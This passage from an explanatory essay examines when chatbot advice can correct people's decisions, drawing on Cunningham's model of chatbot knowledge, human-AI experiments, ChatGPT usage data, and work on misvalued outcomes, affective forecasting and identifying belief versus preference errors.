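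The rule assumes that people know which questions are in each set, even when they don't know the answers. Someone with the headache would have to know that they can't judge it themselves and that the chatbot can. The rule also assumes that asking takes no effort. In an earlier draft, Cunningham's *A Model of Chatbots* (2025), a person consults the chatbot only if they expect their answer to improve by enough to justify the effort of asking. That effort includes describing the situation, so people are less likely to ask a chatbot a question that takes a paragraph to explain than one that takes a sentence.

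Most real questions are partly familiar and partly new. In the fuller version of the model, a question is a list of features, each present (+1) or absent (−1). Each feature has a fixed effect on the answer, and nobody knows these effects at the start. The answer is the total effect of the features that are present minus the total effect of those that are absent. People learn about the effects from past questions whose answers they have seen.

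Suppose the answer is a score for how worrying a headache is, and only three features matter. The person has had two headaches before and later found out how worrying each was. The chatbot has seen one case, which differs from both.

| | Sudden | Stiff neck | New medicine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's first headache | Yes | No | No | −1 |
| Person's second headache | No | No | No | −3 |
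| Chatbot's case | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| Tonight | Yes | Yes | No | ? |

The person's two headaches differ only in how they began, so the person can tell that a sudden start adds 2 to the score. The person has never had a headache with a stiff neck, so they can't tell how much that adds. In Cunningham's model, their best guess for tonight is 1. The chatbot's case matches tonight's headache except that it came on gradually, and adding 2 for the sudden start gives the right answer, 3.

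The expected error depends on how much of the question lies outside past experience:

expected squared error = σ² × ‖(I − P)q‖²

Here *q* is the question written as a list of +1s and −1s, P*q* is the part of it that past cases account for, and (I − P)*q* is the part left over. The double bars with the small 2 mean "square each entry and add the squares". The number σ² measures how uncertain each feature's effect is before anyone has seen a case, and we can set it to 1. Tonight's question is (1, 1, −1). Someone who has never seen a headache has all of *q* left over, for an error of 3. The person in the example has (0, 1, −1) left over, for an error of 2. The chatbot has seen only one case and has an error of about 2.7, so it judges tonight's headache less accurately than the person does. Together, the three cases determine the answer exactly.

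However, the person gets this benefit only if the chatbot tells them about its case. If it gives only its best estimate for tonight, that estimate is about 0.33 in the model, because two of the three features match and one doesn't. The person's own guess was 1, so 0.33 seems reassuring, and averaging the two would move them further from the truth. Someone who knew which case the chatbot had seen could work back from 0.33 to 3, but nobody does this in practice. It would be far easier for the person if the chatbot said that a gradual headache with a stiff neck scored 1.

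Cunningham's summary is that a chatbot helps when its knowledge overlaps with the part of the question that the person doesn't understand. Having seen more cases doesn't help without this overlap. If the chatbot had seen a million headaches, but the stiff neck and the new medicine always appeared together or not at all, it could not separate their effects any better than the person can.

### Who should gain

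In this model, novices gain more than experts because more of each question is new to them. Experts are novices outside their own field, so Cunningham expects doctors to use chatbots for legal questions and lawyers to use them for medical ones. He also expects people to use chatbots more for subjects that many people have written about publicly. A programmer using Python, a popular language, should get more help than one using a company's private language, and a physician should get more than a call-centre worker whose problems are specific to one firm.

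Cunningham also works out what would happen to wages if differences in knowledge were the only reason people's productivity differed. Chatbots would then narrow those differences, so average wages would rise and the highest wages would fall. Measured output could also fall, because people would do for themselves some of what they now pay others to do. These conclusions rest on the model's assumptions, and pay depends on much besides knowledge. *A Question-answering Model of LLM Capabilities*, a draft from December 2025, keeps the same basic rule and describes the predictions about occupations as conjectures.

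### Do people know what they don't know?

Caplin, Deming and colleagues tested something close to the model's central assumption in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024). They showed 732 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces and asked them to estimate the percentage chance that each person was over 21. Half the people pictured were 16 to 19 and half were 23 to 26. Participants had the best chance of winning a bonus if they gave their true estimate.

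The researchers randomly assigned 493 participants to see an AI's estimate for half of the photographs, while the other 239 worked alone throughout. They told the first group that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone.

The researchers used the photographs judged without AI help to measure each participant's ability and calibration. Ability was the share of faces the participant correctly judged to be over or under 21, and calibration was how well their confidence matched that share. A well-calibrated person who is 75% sure on average is right 75% of the time. Without AI help, nearly 80% of participants were overconfident, and confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

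The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points, from about 65.5%. People with less ability gained more, as Cunningham's model predicts. Among people of equal ability, those one standard deviation better calibrated gained a further 1.4 points, a fifth of the average gain. People who had low ability and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. Still, 68% of those who saw the AI's estimates would have done better by copying them.

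A formula in Cunningham's earlier draft helps to explain why confidence matters. Someone combining their own estimate with an assistant's should give the assistant a weight of

*E*(person) / (*E*(person) + *E*(assistant))

where *E* is the expected squared error of each estimate and the two errors are unrelated. If the person's error is 2 and the assistant's is 1, the weight should be two thirds, and the error of the combined estimate is about 0.67. An overconfident person who thinks their own error is only 0.5 will give the assistant a weight of one third and end up with an error of 1. They have still halved their error by consulting it, but they have missed a quarter of the improvement they could have had.

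In Caplin and colleagues' study, the AI narrowed the gap between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles from 5.84 points to 3.86. The researchers estimated that perfect calibration would narrow it further, to 2.30, because the least able participants also tended to be the worst calibrated. That estimate comes from a simulation, and the researchers didn't try to improve anyone's calibration.

The experiment also showed participants the AI's estimate whether or not they wanted it, so overconfidence could only make them give it too little weight. Outside the laboratory, someone who is sure of their answer may never ask a chatbot, so the loss from overconfidence could be larger than the experiment suggests.

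People also have to know what the chatbot knows, and Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) found in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge this badly. The researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, a model now several generations old. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but the problems people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Participants asked to predict ChatGPT's results still expected it to do worse on those problems. They made the same assumption more strongly about other people, for whom it was better justified.

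In a second experiment, parents saw useless answers from a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some saw mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. Others saw answers that were equally useless but stranger. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, but only 39% of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes chose to receive a link to it, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones. A person who judges an assistant this way may stop consulting it on questions it could answer, or rely on it for easy questions that it gets wrong.

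### What people use chatbots for

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. They classified 49% of messages as asking, where the user wanted information or advice, and 40% as doing, where the user wanted ChatGPT to produce something such as an email or code. The other 11% expressed a view or a feeling without requesting anything. Asking grew faster than doing, and by the end of June 2025, 51.6% of messages were asking and 34.6% were doing.

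Cunningham's model fits some kinds of questions better than others. Chatterji and colleagues distinguish seeking information, where the answer is the same for everyone, from practical guidance, where it depends on the user. A request for the Boston Marathon's qualifying times is seeking information, while a request for a training plan for a particular runner is practical guidance. Seeking information, the category that most resembles looking up an existing answer, grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT messages in the year to July 2025, while practical guidance stayed at about 29%.

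At work, by contrast, 56% of messages were "doing" and 35% were "asking". Asking is still the largest category outside work. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT, and that they now use it for doing more than twice as often at work as elsewhere. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out accounts that organisations manage, so it probably understates how common doing is.

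The classifiers recorded what users wanted from ChatGPT, but not whether they already knew the answer or could have found it elsewhere. The data therefore show that people often ask a chatbot questions, as the model requires, but don't test the model's rule for when they ask. The data also can't include questions that never occurred to anyone.

### Waiting to be asked and speaking up

Take 1,000 people with the sudden headache from the earlier examples, all of whom would stay home without advice. Good advice would save each of them 10 on average, or 10,000 in total. Suppose 300 of them wonder whether the headache is dangerous, 300 are sure it is tension, and the other 400 give it no thought. A chatbot that gives perfect advice to everyone who asks will help the 300 who wonder and save 3,000. Making a chatbot more accurate won't help the other 700, because they don't ask.

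An assistant that gives advice unprompted, such as the health app described earlier, can reach people who don't ask for it. The prediction that AI advice could end human mistakes depends on reaching these people, through such assistants or in some other way.

If the attention an alert takes counts as a loss of 0.5 and going to hospital because of one saves 10, alerts are worthwhile only if more than one in twenty sends someone to hospital. People who are unaware of the danger may be the easiest to help, since a single sentence can tell them about it. People who are sure their headache is tension may dismiss the alert. Asking them to explain how they know may help, because in Rozenblit and Keil's research, trying to explain lowered people's confidence even though the researchers did not argue with them. Explaining takes longer than reading a sentence, though, and it may not lower confidence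 about headaches as much as it did about zips.

Researchers have built assistants that intervene in other fields too. MIT IDE's *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI* describes a chatbot that MIT researchers designed to correct users' mistaken thinking about money, and clinical trials have tested checkers that run in the background while doctors work. A chatbot that only answers questions can do some of this by telling people more than they asked for. If someone asks which painkiller to take, a good reply also mentions that a sudden severe headache may need a doctor. This reaches people who don't know about the danger, as long as they ask a question.

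### Private and tacit knowledge

Cunningham's chatbot has only the information in public documents, which leave out much of what Hayek thought was important. They don't record that a particular person gets the same headache every month or lives two hours from the nearest hospital. Cunningham suggests that such private facts may explain why people have mostly used chatbots for advice and made the decisions themselves. Even when the chatbot's answer is worse than the person's own, it may help the person improve theirs, as in the three-feature example.

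People tell a chatbot private facts only if they realise that those facts matter. Someone who doesn't know that a new medicine can cause headaches won't mention that they started one on Monday. A chatbot that asks about medicines before it answers will find this out. A simple rule about when to consult can't capture the difference between this chatbot and one that doesn't ask, because the person's decision to consult is the same with either.

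Some knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people have it but can't put it into words. Parents can often tell that a child is unwell before they can say what has changed. A chatbot can't use this knowledge if the parent can't describe it. But tacit knowledge can make a chatbot more useful, as Cunningham notes, because people often recognise a good picture or poem that they couldn't have made. They can ask for several and choose the best.

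The model also treats the stock of public knowledge as fixed, although people have to keep adding to it. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) presents a theory in which good decisions need both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. Someone who understands how markets work has more reason to think about how much risk they can stand, so an assistant that teaches general facts could encourage people to learn about themselves. An assistant that only recommends an investment could instead leave people who follow it with less reason to learn anything.

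In this theory, a community's general knowledge lasts only if enough people keep learning. Below a critical level, knowledge and the incentive to learn decline together, and the MIT Stone Center warns that personalised advice would then become useless because nobody would understand enough to apply it. Larger and better-connected communities are less at risk. This decline is a theoretical possibility, and it depends on people learning less when they have advice. The Chicago car buyer could rely on a chatbot's list of prices for years without causing it, as long as somebody still collected the prices.

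## Missing information and misvalued outcomes

A chatbot can tell someone in one sentence that a sudden headache may be dangerous, and many people need no other help. Others already know the risk and stay home anyway. Beliefs about options, consequences and probabilities are about the world, so other people can often correct them. It is less clear how someone could be wrong about how much an outcome matters to them.

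### Kinds of error

A missing-information error occurs when a person makes a choice with a higher expected loss because they lack a relevant fact they could have obtained with an acceptable amount of time, effort or money. This definition excludes rational ignorance, so a shopper who pays a few cents too much because another enquiry would have taken an hour has made no error. The missing fact may be a probability, an option the person has never heard of or a danger that never occurred to them.

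An inference error is a worse choice that a person makes because they draw the wrong conclusion from facts they have. For example, a person might know that a symptom is almost as common in harmless headaches as in serious ones, but still take its absence as a sign that their headache is harmless and stay home. Someone else might judge the risk and the losses correctly and still stay home because the headache is "probably nothing".

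A misvalued-outcome error occurs when a person makes a worse choice because they give an outcome too much or too little weight by their own standards. A person can make this error even when they know all the probabilities and reason correctly from them.

Slips are different because they happen after the decision. A person who has chosen the right medicine may pick up the wrong box by accident. Another fact or a better argument would not have prevented this, though a clearer label might have.

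People also choose differently because they want different things, which is not an error. Suppose someone has spent years in and out of hospitals and, having thought it over, would rather accept some risk than spend another night in one. For this person, going to hospital has a loss of 30 instead of 10, and staying home has an expected loss of 20, so they should stay home. An assistant that assumes the usual 10 will treat their choice as a mistake.

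### Two people who stay home

Person A gives the harm of late treatment its full weight of 400 but believes the risk is only 1%. To A, staying home has an expected loss of 4, which is below the 10 for going to the hospital, so A stays home. Person B knows the risk is 5% but gives the harm a weight of only 150. To B, staying home has an expected loss of 7.5, so B stays home too.

If a friend tells them both that the risk is 5%, A recalculates the expected harm as 20 and goes to hospital. B gets 7.5 again and stays. Repeating the figure would not change B's decision, because B already agrees with it. B would go if a vivid account of late treatment made the harm feel as bad as 400, but the same account would not change A's decision, because A already gives the harm that weight and thinks it very unlikely.

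One person can also make both mistakes. In this table, each person goes to hospital once their figure for staying home is above 10.

| | Believed risk | Weight on the harm | Loss of staying, by own reckoning | After learning the true risk | After weighing the harm at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 400 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| B | 5% | 150 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 20 |
| C | 3% | 250 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 12 |
| D | 2% | 150 | 3 | 7.5 | 8 |

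Either correction alone is enough to change C's choice, but D needs both. A friend who told D the true risk and saw no change might therefore wrongly conclude that D already knew it. All four people make the same choice at first, and telling them apart by their choices is a separate problem.

At a risk of 5%, staying home is worse whenever the harm from late treatment is above 200, because 5% of 200 is 10. So B does not need to value the harm at exactly 400, only to judge whether late treatment is more than twenty times as bad as a wasted evening in hospital.

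B might feel the harm as 150 because B imagines a few extra days in bed and has never heard that the delay could mean losing the ability to speak. In that case B lacks a fact, and learning it could raise the weight B gives the harm. Here B misjudges the size of the loss instead of its probability, but the error still comes from missing information. B misvalues the outcome only if B knows what late treatment can do and still gives it less weight than it has by B's own standard.

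This could happen when the harm lies in the future. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a review of research on how people predict their feelings, describes a tendency called future anhedonia, in which people expect a cash prize received today to please them more than the same prize received later. Similarly, a disability that would begin next week and last for years might seem milder to B tonight than it would turn out to be.

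### How outcomes feel

To say that B misvalues the harm, we need to know what the harm is worth to B. One proposal is that an outcome's value is how good or bad it feels to live through. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in a person's choice, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain it brings. Their example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. Judging only by his choices, we would conclude that the toasters were equally good for him.

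In *Miswanting*, Gilbert and Wilson (2006) describe wanting as a prediction of liking. Someone who wants a doughnut, for example, expects it to make them feel better. If Gilbert and Wilson are right, B's weight of 150 is a forecast of how bad the harm will feel, and it can be wrong.

People are good at predicting whether an event will feel good or bad, but psychologists have often found that they overestimate how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last. This error is called the impact bias. The Happier Lives Institute describes a study in which kidney patients expected a transplant to raise their quality of life by about 25 points out of 100. A year after the operation, they put the gain at 15. One cause is focalism, the tendency to overestimate how much one will think about an event once it has happened (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005). Someone who buys a new car for the pleasure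 it will bring may therefore be better off spending the money on something else. Another cause is that people overlook their ability to make sense of bad events and recover from them.

Healthy people may overestimate how much illness would lower their mood. In one study that the Happier Lives Institute reports, dialysis patients and healthy people rated their mood on a scale from −2 to 2. The patients averaged 0.7 and the healthy people 0.8. But the healthy people predicted that their mood would be −0.4 if they were on dialysis, a fall of 1.2 points, compared with the observed difference of 0.1.

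*Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2003) reports that when other researchers made the scales more precise, the gap between patients' and non-patients' ratings grew. This is evidence against the explanation that patients use the scales differently, so that a 0.7 from a patient means less than a 0.7 from someone healthy.

In the headache case, these findings favour B. If the harm is a disability, and people adapt to disabilities better than they expect, 150 may be nearer the truth than 400. The findings don't make death any less bad, since only survivors can report their mood. The Happier Lives Institute argues that people adapt less to depression than to paraplegia and that most people expect the opposite, so they may give too much weight to some conditions and too little to others.

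Psychologists disagree about how large these errors are. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that the usual procedure exaggerates errors about intensity because researchers often ask people how they will feel about an event and later ask how they feel in general. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis left out many contrary studies and miscoded some of those it included. Levine and colleagues responded that other procedures show more clearly which features of an emotion people can predict. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, reviewed recent studies and found overestimates, underestimates and accurate forecasts.

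People's errors in predicting their feelings seem to be small for ordinary days. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, had 209 people predict each evening how they would feel the next day, then prompted them nine times a day to rate how they felt. On a 100-point scale, people overestimated their positive feelings by about 3 points and their negative feelings by about 6. They also correctly predicted which days would be better or worse than usual. Their forecasts of negative feelings for a whole week were about 16 points too high, but when they looked back at the end of the week, the overestimate was only 8 points.

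A forecast's accuracy depends on whether we compare it with experience or with memory, and people can prefer the more painful of two experiences because they remember it more kindly. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment with 682 colonoscopy patients. For half of them, the doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination. The extra minute was uncomfortable but, for many patients, less painful than what came before, and the patients who had it rated the whole procedure as better. People judge an episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Kahneman and colleagues say the right measure adds up the feelings of every moment, but someone who will remember an operation for years might reasonably care about the memory as well.

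The main objection to judging outcomes by experience is that people care about more than how they feel. They may want to know a frightening diagnosis or keep a promise that makes them miserable, and it would be odd to call that a mistake. Kahneman and colleagues accept this and limit their analysis to cases where a separate value judgement has already made experience the criterion. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explored using experienced utility to appraise economic policies, where forecasting errors distort the preferences that economists usually rely on. This use also requires a prior judgement that policies should be assessed by how people feel.

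### What a better-informed person would want

The economist John Harsanyi proposed in the 1970s that we should look at a person's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. On this view, B is in error if, and only if, more knowledge or clearer thought would raise the weight B gives to 150. An apparent misvaluation then always comes from a missing fact, a faulty inference or a passing mood.

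But knowledge can change what people want in ways that have nothing to do with what is good for them. A beginner at chess gains a lot from a lesson on openings. If the same person knew everything about chess, they would have no use for the lesson, so their preference would be a poor guide to what is good for the beginner.

The American philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by treating the better-informed person as an adviser. On his account, something is good for you if a fully informed and fully rational version of you would want you to want it in your actual situation. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels unwell and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make it worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

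The philosopher David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could be so well informed. The adviser would have to know what each possible life is like from the inside. But living one life changes how the next one feels. Someone who has lived in a great city can't then experience a sheltered village as its inhabitants do. The adviser might forget each life before starting another and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubted that one person could then weigh the lives fairly. He also suggested that the adviser might see the actual person's limited life much as we see life after severe brain damage. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that that much experience would change the adviser's character, and the actual person might then have no reason to accept the advice as an expression of their own values.

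These objections are strongest when someone compares whole ways of life. To advise B, a person needs to know only what late treatment does to people and what an evening in hospital is like. Many former patients know both without having lived every possible life. Lonnie's case is easier still, because a doctor could give the right advice without considering Lonnie's values.

### What people conclude for themselves

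A less demanding standard is the person's own judgement after they have learned the relevant facts and thought about them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the "nudge" (a way of presenting options that steers people without removing any), aim to make people better off in those people's own judgement. They count a decision as bad if the person would have chosen differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental abilities and complete self-control.

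Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that there may be no hidden true preference for the person to find. In one of their examples, experimenters gave some students a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for. They asked other students how much money they would take instead of a mug. Both groups were choosing between going home with a mug and going home with money, but the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. Being told that you already own a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

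Infante and colleagues think that economists who look for the "real" valuation imagine a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists can study the shell's biases, but nobody has explained how the mind of the agent inside works, or why an agent with such clear preferences should exist.

They allow that some cases are straightforward. Several companies may sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, and people often fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely assume that customers want to pay less for the same thing, so those who overpay are making a mistake. The assumption is safe because price ranks the tariffs objectively, whereas mugs have no such ranking.

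One reply, in *The econ within or the econ above*, is that we can do without the inner agent. The paper bases the idea of a corrected preference on structural rather than procedural rationality. Philosophers usually understand structural rationality as coherence among a person's attitudes. If B would pay a great deal to insure against losing the power of speech but does nothing to avoid it tonight, B's attitudes don't fit together, and B can notice this without any inner agent. But B could make them fit either by taking precautions tonight or by being willing to pay less for the insurance, so coherence alone doesn't show which attitude should change.

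The objection matters less when every answer the person might settle on leads to the same choice. Suppose B, asked on different days and in different moods, gives the harm a weight anywhere between 300 and 500. All of these are above 200, so B should go to hospital, and tonight's 150 is a mistake whichever is right. If B's considered answers instead range from 150 to 400, some favour staying home and others favour going. B then has no settled standard by which 150 is a mistake, and an assistant that pushed B towards 400 would be choosing for B.

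"By that person's own standard" is best read as meaning by their own considered judgement. Evidence about later experience and the testimony of former patients still matter to that judgement, because most people care a good deal about how things will feel and would want to know if they had predicted it wrongly.

### The hungry shopper

Loewenstein and colleagues call it projection bias when people exaggerate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones. People usually know which way their tastes will change, but they underestimate how far. In symbols, a person whose current state is *s′* predicts how much they will enjoy something in a future state *s* as:

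predicted enjoyment = (1 − α) × enjoyment in *s* + α × enjoyment in *s′*

If α is 0, the prediction is correct. If α is 1, the person expects to feel exactly as they do now.

Suppose a hungry shopper is deciding whether to buy a second pizza for tomorrow, when they know they will be full from a large lunch. The pizza would bring 8 units of enjoyment to someone hungry and 2 to someone full, and its price is equivalent to 4 units, so the shopper shouldn't buy it. But with an α of 0.4, they expect 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 units of enjoyment and buy it.

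The best evidence comes from a study by Read and van Leeuwen, which Loewenstein and colleagues describe. Office workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Some chose late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and others just after lunch. The snack would arrive at one of the same two times. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar.

| | Will be hungry at delivery | Will have eaten |
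|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Had eaten when choosing | 56% | 26% |

If people had predicted their tastes perfectly, the two rows would be the same. Hungry people did allow for being less hungry after lunch, since 42% is well below 78%. They didn't allow for it enough, since only 26% of people who had just eaten wanted an unhealthy snack for the same time of day. Everyone in the study had felt both hungry and full on thousands of days, so lack of experience can't explain the error.

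The shopper with the pizza seems to know every relevant fact about the world, including the price, what pizza tastes like and that they will have had lunch. They give tomorrow's pizza too much weight, which fits the definition of a misvalued-outcome error if they want it for enjoyment. But their mistake is also a false belief about the future, and they might put the pizza back if an assistant reminded them that they had thrown away the last three extra ones. We could equally say that they lacked information about themselves.

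People may not need a new fact to make better predictions. Loewenstein and colleagues mention research in which healthy people thought more carefully about how patients adapt to illness, and then made predictions closer to what patients report. These people already knew that human beings get used to things but hadn't applied this to the illness, which looks like an inference error. Asking them to look beyond the illness to the rest of a patient's life made their estimates worse.

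Infante and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion from the same snack study. They agree that the time of day when people choose is a poor reason for wanting a different snack next week, but deny that this shows whether an apple or a chocolate bar is the rational choice. Loewenstein and colleagues reach a firmer conclusion because they treat people's tastes in the matching state as their true preferences. That assumption is hard to dispute when the food ends up in the bin, but less so when a hungry worker enjoys the chocolate bar and would still rather have wanted the apple.

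### Starting to smoke and trying to stop

Loewenstein and colleagues also describe a stressed student who starts smoking and plans to quit at graduation, but by then is addicted and carries on. The student might have read all the statistics on lung cancer and how hard it is to quit, and still have underestimated how much they would want a cigarette. The student makes the same mistake as the shopper, but the result is worse because smoking, unlike the pizza, changes the student's tastes for years.

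An addicted smoker knows well what craving is like. If they have decided on reflection that they would rather quit, they misvalue the next cigarette each time they give in, and repeating the risks to them is like telling B about the 5%. Another smoker who knows just as much, but has no wish to stop and accepts the danger for the sake of the pleasure, simply has different aims.

We can't simply treat a smoker's calm judgement as their real standard, because calm people make projection errors too. Loewenstein and colleagues point to evidence that people underestimate how a strong feeling will affect them when they aren't feeling it. A calm smoker who resolves to quit may be underestimating how miserable the first month will be, just as a craving smoker may be ignoring the thirty years after it. A smoker who has quit before and relapsed has better grounds for a judgement than one who knows only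 one of the two states, but may still judge differently in each.

### Becoming a parent

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences can't be valued in advance. Someone who has never been a parent can't know what being one is like, and so can't know how much they would value it. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because it teaches something that can only be learned by going through it. Parenthood may also be personally transformative, meaning that it changes what people want. A person who now loves parties may come to prefer staying in with the family.

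In a choice such as whether to become a parent, not knowing a fact and not knowing a value are the same thing, because the person needs to know what parenthood would be like for them to decide how much weight to give it.

Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that an assistant couldn't fill the gap by collecting the reports of people who already have children, even if it were unbiased and drew correct conclusions from all existing data. Utility has no natural zero or unit, so one person's figures can't be compared with another's unless their scales share at least two fixed points, as Celsius and Fahrenheit share the freezing and boiling points of water. Nobody has found such points for how much people value their lives. Ratings such as "liked" or "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may use the same words to mean different things.

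A system could also use personal data, such as how often someone watches videos of babies. But to make a forecast from this, it needs a general rule, based on other people, about those who watch such videos. A rule based only on the person's own past choices couldn't cover a choice like this one. Villiger concludes that the prediction will rest either on other people's values for parenthood or on the person's own values for something else.

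This seems to undervalue the evidence. Villiger accepts that film recommendations are useful, and they also depend partly on what other viewers liked. If nearly everyone in circumstances like mine regretted a choice, I would have a reason to avoid it, even though I could not say how it would feel. Whether acting on that reason is rational depends on whether a person must grasp the value of an outcome for themselves or needs only an accurate estimate of it. Paul thinks a person who relied on the estimate alone would be alienated from their own choice.

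The second difficulty would remain even if the forecast were perfect. Suppose that the person gives parenthood little weight now but would value it highly after having a child. Villiger points out that someone has to decide how much the later preferences should count against the present ones, and that no prediction can settle this. The person may choose well by one of these standards and badly by the other. The phrase "by that person's own standard" then has no single meaning, and neither choice is a misvalued-outcome error as defined here.

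Villiger notes that serious illness can also be transformative, so the headache example has some of the same difficulty. Nobody who has always been able to speak knows what it is like to lose their speech. B can still make a good decision without knowing the exact weight, because B only needs to know whether it is above 200.

### Deciding about a pension

The two kinds of error are easiest to tell apart when a person already knows what they want but lacks a fact about how to get it. For example, someone choosing between two pension funds that hold the same shares may not know that one charges three times the fees of the other. Like the electricity customers, they want more money, so a chatbot only needs to tell them the fees.

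How much to save is harder, because it depends on how much they will mind being poor at 80. At 30, they may underestimate this, just as the hungry shopper overestimated the pizza. Whether to call this a missing fact or a misjudged value is mostly a matter of description, but the distinction still affects what will help. Information about interest rates won't persuade someone who can't imagine being old. Hearing from an 80-year-old neighbour might, and so might being asked what they would want if they were moving into that neighbour's flat next month.

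Someone who gives up their job to enter a monastery may stop caring about money. An assistant can tell a person considering this what the monastery requires and what people who left it say about it, but it can't tell them that they have misjudged what the life is worth unless they already have a standard that applies both before and after the change.

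## Why choices alone do not reveal the kind of error

Person A, from the examples above, stays home with a sudden headache because A puts the risk of a serious cause at 1%, although A gives the harm of late treatment its full weight of 400. Person E also stays home, knowing that the risk is 5% but giving the harm a weight of only 80. A lacks a fact, while E may be misvaluing the harm or, if 80 is E's considered view, may be making no mistake. An assistant needs to say different things to A and E, but it may not be able to tell them apart from their choices.

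### Only the product matters

A's expected loss from staying home is 0.01 × 400 = 4, and E's is 0.05 × 80, which is also 4. If we changed the loss from going to hospital, for example by moving the hospital closer or shortening the wait, both people would go whenever that loss was below 4 and stay home whenever it was above 4. We would never see them choose differently, however many headaches we observed. Someone who believes 2% and gives the harm a weight of 200 would also make the same choices, as would someone who believes 0.5% and gives it 800. We can infer only the product, 4, from these choices, and infinitely many pairs of beliefs and weights have that product.

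The same thing can happen with any number of states and options. Start with a person's probabilities P(*s*) and losses L(*a*, *s*), and pick any positive number *c*(*s*) for each state. Multiply the probability of the state by that number, and divide every loss in the state by it:

P′(*s*) = *c*(*s*) × P(*s*) / Z

L′(*a*, *s*) = L(*a*, *s*) / *c*(*s*)

Z is the sum of *c*(*s*) × P(*s*) over all the states, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When we multiply P′ by L′ to calculate an expected loss, *c*(*s*) cancels. The new expected loss of every option is therefore the old one divided by Z, so the options keep the same order. A person with the new beliefs and losses would make the same choices as the original person.

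To turn A's beliefs into E's, we set *c* to 5 for the serious cause and to about 0.96 for the harmless one. The harm of 400 becomes 80, as it should. But the recipe also changes the loss from going to hospital. If A loses 10 by spending the evening there, whatever the cause, the other person must lose 2 if the cause is serious and about 10.4 if it is harmless. This is plausible, because people may mind the wait less when they turn out to need the treatment. Economists call such preferences state-dependent, meaning that how much something matters to a person depends on which state holds.

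If E instead minds losing the evening equally whether the headache is serious or harmless, a signal can distinguish A from E. In the earlier example, a stiff neck was four times as common with serious headaches as with harmless ones, so it raises A's estimate of the risk from 1% to 3.9% and E's from 5% to 17%. Staying home now has an expected loss of 15.5 for A and 13.9 for E. If going to hospital had a loss of 15, A would go and E would stay. The gap is small, and it disappears if E's losses depend on the state in the way just described.

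Savage's theory infers definite beliefs from choices by assuming that the utility of an outcome is the same in every state. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) explain in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that separating what a person believes from what they like depends on this assumption. It is reasonable for a bet on a coin, but much less so for illness, which can change how much people care about money, comfort and time.

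Economists who study discrimination have the same difficulty. An employer who hires few women may dislike hiring them (taste-based discrimination) or may be relying on beliefs about how productive women are on average (statistical discrimination). Those beliefs may also be false. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) draws curves joining all the combinations of preferences and beliefs that produce the same amount of discrimination. It also reviews the economics literature from 1990 to 2018 and finds that fewer than 7% of the papers considered inaccurate beliefs. Researchers who leave them out can mistake a false belief for a dislike. The difference matters because giving employers accurate figures could correct the belief but would do little about the dislike.

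### Judges and bail

American judges decide whether to release defendants awaiting trial, partly by predicting whether they will fail to appear in court. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, works out when records of such decisions can show that a judge predicts badly.

Suppose a judge releases many people with long records, who often fail to appear, and detains people with short records, who seldom do. The judge may be misjudging risk, or may think it worse to detain people with long records. Rambachan proves that if every recorded characteristic of a defendant may affect the judge's preferences, some set of preferences can account for the decisions. The only condition is that, among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, those detained could have been at least as risky as those released.

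Nobody can check this condition directly, because a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date. Judges also see things that are not in the records, such as how a defendant behaves at the hearing. Without assumptions about what detained defendants would have done, we cannot rule out that the judge detained exactly those who would have failed to appear. So a test needs assumptions about the judge's preferences and a limit on how risky the detained defendants could have been.

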